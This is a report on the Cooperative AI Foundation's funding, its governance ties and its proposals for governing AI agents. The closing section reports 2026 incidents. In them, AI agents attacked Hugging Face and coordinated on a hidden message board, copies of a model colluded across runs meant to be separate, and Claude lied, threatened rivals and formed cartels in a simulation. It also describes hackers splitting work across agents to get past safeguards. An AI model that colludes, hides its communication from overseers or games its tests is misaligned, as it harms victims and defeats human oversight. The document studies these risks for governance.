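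The Foundation committed £1.81 million to grants in 2023, which was more than its target, but in 2024 it had trouble finding enough work to fund. It had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research that year if it received enough good proposals. It received just over 350 applications and funded three, for £657,000 in total. In response, it described more precisely what it wanted and asked only the best applicants for a full proposal. At the end of 2024, its reserves would have covered about a year and a half of spending at that year's rate.

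### Who the Foundation shares with the Centre

Dafoe signed GovAI's annual report for 2020 as director and as an associate professor at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Centre left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, and Dafoe moved to DeepMind around the same time. Ben Garfinkel took over as director.

Before it had its own legal status, the Centre operated for a time under Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted several projects. An undated GovAI statement from that period lists Dafoe as chair of the Centre's advisers and head of long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. The Centre is now an American nonprofit with a British subsidiary and a board of four, none of whom is a trustee of the Foundation.

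Old titles survive on several websites, so the dates in this table matter.

| Date | Who | At the Centre | At the Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Dafoe | Director (GovAI) | Lead author of the agenda that inspired it |
| December 2020 | Several Centre staff | Dafoe's colleagues | Received thanks in the 2020 agenda |
| After 2020 (old title, still online in May 2026) | Dafoe | President (Cooperative AI Foundation) | Trustee from 30 June 2021 |
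| Undated, under Effective Ventures | Dafoe | Chair of the advisers (GovAI) | Trustee, and chair until 14 May 2025 |
| Undated, under Effective Ventures | Center for Emerging Risk Research | One of several funders (GovAI) | Main funder since 2021 |
| November 2026 | Dafoe | Affiliate (GovAI) | Trustee on the May 2026 register |
| November 2026 | Hammond | Affiliate (GovAI) | Research director |
| November 2026 | Tantum Collins | Affiliate (GovAI) | Co-author of the 2020 agenda, with no post |

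Dafoe's formal role at the Centre has shrunk steadily. The Centre's affiliates are not on its staff. It lists about 25 of them, including people at universities, think tanks and companies, and Hammond is the only one on the Foundation's staff. The shared funder is also a weaker link than it might seem, because most of the Centre's money had come from another donor, Open Philanthropy.

The Foundation has closer ties to Google DeepMind than to the Centre. Dafoe is now the company's senior director of frontier strategy and governance. Graepel and three of the seven advisers listed on the Foundation's website in May 2026 also work there. The company helped the Foundation run a contest for cooperative AI agents in 2023. These ties are not very surprising, since most of the people who wrote the 2020 agenda worked at the company.

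### Independence and conflicts of interest

Three of the five trustees on the May 2026 register work for organisations with a stake in what the Foundation does. Dafoe and Graepel work for a leading AI developer, and Clifton is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures.

Suppose the Foundation considered asking regulators to make companies test how their AI agents behave around other companies' agents. Google DeepMind, which employs two of the trustees, would have to pay for some of those tests, so it would have an interest in the decision. Those two trustees might also know better than anyone else on the board which tests would work. A charity in a young technical field can hardly avoid this trade-off, but it needs clear rules about when trustees with such ties should step aside.

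In a statement published during its Effective Ventures period, the Centre acknowledged that Dafoe's two roles called for "careful attention to conflicts of interest". It said it would ask staff and affiliates to withdraw from decisions in which they had a moderate or strong conflict. Those with a strong conflict were also not to offer opinions that could bias the decision. The Centre did not accept donations from for-profit companies.

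The Foundation also has a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, but the register gives only its title. The register therefore doesn't show whether a trustee from Google DeepMind would have to leave the room in the example above.

The accounts show no sign of improper dealing. The Foundation reported no related-party transactions in 2023 or 2024, which are deals with trustees, their close relatives or organisations they control. The auditors checked whether that record was complete and gave the accounts a clean opinion. The accounts are useful evidence about money but reveal little about influence, because a trustee can favour an employer's point of view without any payment. They also cover only years before Clifton joined the board.

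The funder has also been linked to the board through Anthropic. It invested in two of the company's early funding rounds, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, and Amodei was a trustee of the Foundation until March 2025 while leading the company. Nothing in the accounts suggests that this affected a decision.

Dependence on one funder probably limits the Foundation's independence more than any single trustee's job does. Clifton can withdraw from a vote, but Macroscopic Ventures would still provide nearly all the money, and staff would know it. The four-year commitment had begun by 2023, so it should end by December 2026 at the latest unless the funder has renewed it. The Foundation's strategy in its report for 2024 included working with other funders, though mainly to bring more money into the field. For Goebelbecker, finding some of that money for the Foundation itself would do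 more for its independence than a stricter recusal rule.

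## Governance work at the Foundation and the Centre from 2023 to 2026

Dafoe and his co-authors argued in 2020 that lasting cooperation often needs institutions. Since 2023, staff at the Foundation and the Centre have proposed institutions for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as buying goods or writing software with little supervision. But the Foundation has spent most of its grant money on technical research into how agents cooperate.

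### The Foundation's proposals

The Foundation's early policy work was about testing. Hammond gave a talk, also called *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, while the UK government was setting up its AI Safety Institute. He said the Foundation was preparing safety tests for the institute involving several AI systems at once. In its strategy for that year, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) explained that systems which are safe on their own may still cause harm together. It also said it wanted to "control" cooperation rather than "encourage" it, because AI systems might cooperate in undesirable ways.

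In June 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation held a retreat in California for researchers from industry, universities and nonprofits. *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024), which presents the Foundation's conclusions on governance from the retreat, argues that governing AI agents, like governing people or organisations, requires identifying them, tracking what they do and responding to bad behaviour. The Foundation therefore called for work on agent IDs, tracking tools and liability. It also wanted evaluators to test several agents together, and it expected private companies to build much of this because regulators could not do so alone.

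The retreat's participants also expected companies and countries to gain an advantage by reducing human oversight of their agents. This is the racing problem from Dafoe's 2018 agenda. The Foundation asked for "regulatory management" of this pressure but didn't say what that would involve.

In February 2025 the Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Hammond wrote with more than 40 others. It divides failures into three kinds according to the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but fail, as when two rescue drones search the same field and leave another unsearched. In conflict, their interests differ and they harm each other. In collusion, they cooperate when they shouldn't, for example by keeping prices high.

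Hammond and his co-authors also list seven risk factors. Two, information asymmetries and commitment problems, are Fearon's two main explanations for war. The others are network effects, selection pressures (competition that favours some kinds of agent), destabilising dynamics such as the feedback behind a flash crash, emergent agency (a group with goals or abilities that no member has) and security weaknesses that arise when agents interact.

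The policy advice was fairly general at this stage. In its summary, *New Report* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation recommended extending safety research beyond single systems and involving many kinds of organisation in governance. It also acknowledged unsolved problems of fairness and collective responsibility. For instance, it is not obvious who should pay if ten companies' agents crash a market together.

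That August, staff members Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) made more specific proposals in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*. They compared agents to ships, which broadcast their identity and position so that others can avoid them, and called for registries of AI models, unique IDs and a central system for reporting incidents. They also welcomed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as the first governance framework to recognise the risks of agents interacting. In December the Foundation took part in the Athens Roundtable, a policy meeting in London. It added in its account, *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025), that monitoring must cover groups of agents because some incidents have no single obvious point of failure.

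The fullest version of these proposals is a memo of September 2026, which grew out of a Paris workshop that the Foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) gives five areas for action:

- **Identify:** create standard agent IDs and model registries.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave around other agents, including whether they collude.
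- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed of the agents.
- **Report:** collect reports of incidents before they grow.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

Eight days later the Foundation presented the same five actions as a "blueprint" at an online seminar. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the panel was to discuss how to carry out each action and who should be responsible for it. Four of the actions go back to the 2024 retreat, and staff had added the fifth, incident reporting, by August 2025. The Foundation's proposals had changed little in two years, but it was still asking who should carry them out.

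### Where the grants went

The Cooperative AI Foundation had published details of 12 grants by December 2024 and five more by July 2025. The table groups all 17 by main purpose, based on the Foundation's summaries. A grant counts as governance if the project studies how governments or other bodies should govern AI. The middle row covers technical projects on norms, voting or the design of rules, which count as institutions in the broad sense used in the 2020 agenda. Values are approximate, converted at $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and 10 Swedish kronor to the dollar.

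| Main purpose | Grants | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance of AI | 1 | $0.04m | 1% |
| Norms, voting and rule design | 3 | $0.67m | 18% |
| Other technical research | 13 | $3.00m | 81% |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's one governance grant gave the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute 373,000 kronor for an initial study of how interacting AI agents might threaten international peace. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, a grant to a peace researcher at Uppsala to measure AI systems' ability to coerce counts here as technical. Counting it as governance would raise governance's share to just under 3%.

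The Cooperative AI Foundation lists 15 seminars from June 2025 to November 2026. Only the blueprint seminar has "governance" in its title, though two others are about democracy.

The grants understate the Foundation's interest in governance, because its own staff ran the retreat and the workshop, and because the call for proposals in its *Research Grants 2025* excluded advocacy and education. Even so, up to mid-2025 the Foundation mainly funded computer science, though it also made governance proposals. That may have changed since. In June 2026 it announced a $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, worth nearly three times as much as all 17 grants combined.

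### The Centre's work on AI agents

Alan Chan, a senior research fellow, has done much of the Centre's work on agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that governing agents requires knowing where, why, how and by whom they are used. It examined three ways to find out: identifiers that show an agent is involved, monitoring that can stop bad behaviour as it happens, and logs for investigating it afterwards. The paper did not recommend introducing these measures immediately, because information about an agent may reveal a great deal about its user.

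A year later, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked beyond information to the systems that agents would need around them. They compared AI safety to road safety, which can be improved by training drivers or by adding traffic lights and roundabouts. They classed most safety research, including an earlier article on cooperation by Dafoe and others, with driver training because it tries to improve the agents themselves, and they wanted more work on the systems around agents.

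Chan and colleagues' "infrastructure" is very close to what the 2020 agenda calls institutions. It includes systems for tracing actions to people, undoing an agent's mistakes, and enforcing agreements between agents. They think enforcement and shared communication protocols matter most for cooperation problems, while human oversight and ways to reverse actions matter most for misuse or misaligned AI. Identifiers can help with both.

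People from both organisations worked on these papers. Hammond co-wrote the 2024 paper with Chan, Markus Anderljung and others from the Centre. Hadfield, already a trustee of the Foundation, was a senior author of the 2025 paper alongside Anderljung. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists Chan under the Centre. Another of its authors, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, is now an affiliate of the Centre, according to GovAI.

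These author lists show that a few people carried ideas between the two organisations, which helps explain why both recommend agent IDs. They don't show a formal partnership or shared funding. The papers had many other authors, and Hadfield signed hers as a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Dafoe is not an author of any of the three.

### How an agent identifier would work

Suppose a café's AI agent orders coffee beans from a supplier's agent and promises to pay in 30 days. Combining the two papers by Chan and his co-authors, an identifier could work like this:

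1. The company that runs the café's agent confirms who the café is and links that legal identity to this particular copy of the agent.
2. An auditor certifies facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use and how much it may do without asking a human.
3. The agent receives a unique ID, with cryptography to prevent forgery. The ID links to the certificates and perhaps to a record of the agent's goals, its permissions and whether another agent created it.
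4. The company running the agent attaches the ID to its messages. The supplier's agent checks it before accepting the order and can refuse an agent that has none.
5. If the café doesn't pay, the supplier reports the ID. A regulator can then ask the company to investigate or shut down the agent, and a court can pursue the café.

The supplier does not need to know the café's name at the start. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only after a dispute. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to demand the name, and on what grounds.

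The ID eases a commitment problem. Without it, the café could take the beans without paying, delete its agent and come back under a new name. A supplier who knows this would demand payment first, but then the café would have to trust the supplier to deliver. The ID makes the café's promise to pay more believable because the café can no longer escape the consequences of breaking it.

However, the ID doesn't enforce anything by itself. The café has to fear a court, a fine or a loss of customers. IDs are therefore most useful where institutions already work, and would help rival great powers less, because they have no court above them.

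Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. One study found that websites TRUSTe had certified were less trustworthy than those it had not. IDs carry risks too, since thieves could steal them, attackers could use them to pick targets, and whistleblowers could lose their anonymity.

### Dafoe's views since joining Google DeepMind

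Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had left the Centre because he could advise DeepMind's leaders better from inside the company. He said that the ideas and character of decision-makers matter a great deal at turning points in history. In his 2018 agenda, he had instead put the most emphasis on institutions.

He was especially hopeful about AI that helps people reach agreements. One of his ideas is to seal two parties' AI delegates in a box and let out only a proposed deal, or word that there is none, so that neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. The Foundation's 2024 retreat produced a similar proposal for negotiators who cannot risk being seen offering a compromise.

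The box would protect secrets, but buyers and sellers would still have a reason to lie. If a seller will accept 40, a buyer will pay 60 and the box sets the price halfway between the limits they report, honest reports give a price of 50. A buyer who claims a limit of 50 pays only 45. If the seller also exaggerates and demands 55, there is no deal, although both could have gained from one.

Dafoe also discussed the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", his name for the idea that AI with general human-level abilities or better will become so good at cooperating that it solves the world's coordination problems. If this were true, he said, people could concentrate on making such AI safe and leave the rest to it. He doubted it, partly because AI systems may have stranger goals than humans do and may, for instance, accept all-or-nothing gambles that most humans avoid. A system in a negotiation also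 has little reason to let its opponent inspect its inner workings. He worried, too, that AI systems could cooperate so well that they leave humans out.

When Wiblin asked about the practical agenda, Dafoe began with benchmarks, which he said the Foundation had found especially valuable because they give researchers a target. Several of the grants fit this view, as they paid for contests or tests of cooperative skill.

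### Evidence from CoopEval

*CoopEval*, which compared remedies such as contracts and reputation, tests the rules as well as the agents. Tewolde and colleagues used four games, matched the six models in every combination and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They told every model to maximise its own points.

Each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the players voted on the proposals. A good mediator might cooperate on behalf of both players if both hand over their decisions, and defect if only one does. A contract might make a player who defects against a cooperator pay compensation.

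Contracts and mediators worked best on average, but results varied widely between models. With a mediator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.243. Contracts made the group better off but divided the gains unevenly. One version of Gemini scored 1.138 with contracts, more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated. Claude scored only 0.557, and Tewolde and colleagues note that it was sometimes too nice.

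The reputation results matter for agent identifiers because an ID lets others look up an agent's record. The models used such records poorly, cooperating less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with a stranger with no history. Tewolde suggests that the models may have needed a shared norm for interpreting what they saw. IDs may therefore be more useful for making contracts enforceable than for helping agents judge each other, at least with models like these, which all date from 2025 or earlier.

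Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains stable under every remedy, which is a limit of the theory behind the benchmark. The games also have no bystanders, so a high score can't show whether cooperation would hurt anyone else. Tewolde and his collaborators are now studying whether the same remedies make harmful collusion easier.

### The Foundation's reading of the 2026 incidents

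In two incidents in 2026, AI agents cooperated when nobody wanted them to. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents shared methods on a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across runs that were supposed to be separate.

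Anderson, the Foundation's research strategist, draws four lessons. The first is that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, hackers got past the company's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. Another lesson is that copies of a model may all go wrong at once, so a monitor should be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different model family.

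Anderson also expects rogue groups to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a big goal needs more help. The evidence for this is weak so far. The OpenAI agents pursued only the modest aim of finding the answers to their test, and Anderson calls the incident mixed evidence. The group's effect on its members is also unclear, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and the agents that found the message board had probably been looking for ways to cheat already.

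The last lesson has better support. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Anthropic had the opposite problem when it trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to do business. In a simulated market, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels, and this behaviour disappeared after Anthropic dropped that training. Developers may therefore get collusion if they train agents to work together, and conflict if they train them to stand up for themselves. This makes the worry about collusion in the 2020 agenda much more concrete and is a reason to put more effort into outside checks on agents.

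The Hugging Face attack also showed the problem that agent identifiers are meant to solve. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI or ask it to intervene. The two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations came together. An ID that agents show voluntarily might not have helped, because an agent that is breaking the rules has reason to hide it. *Who Owns This Agent?* instead calls for a protocol that would let a victim report suspicious activity and have the responsible AI company quickly trace it to the agent. Such a protocol could have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, but it would not have prevented the agents from working together.
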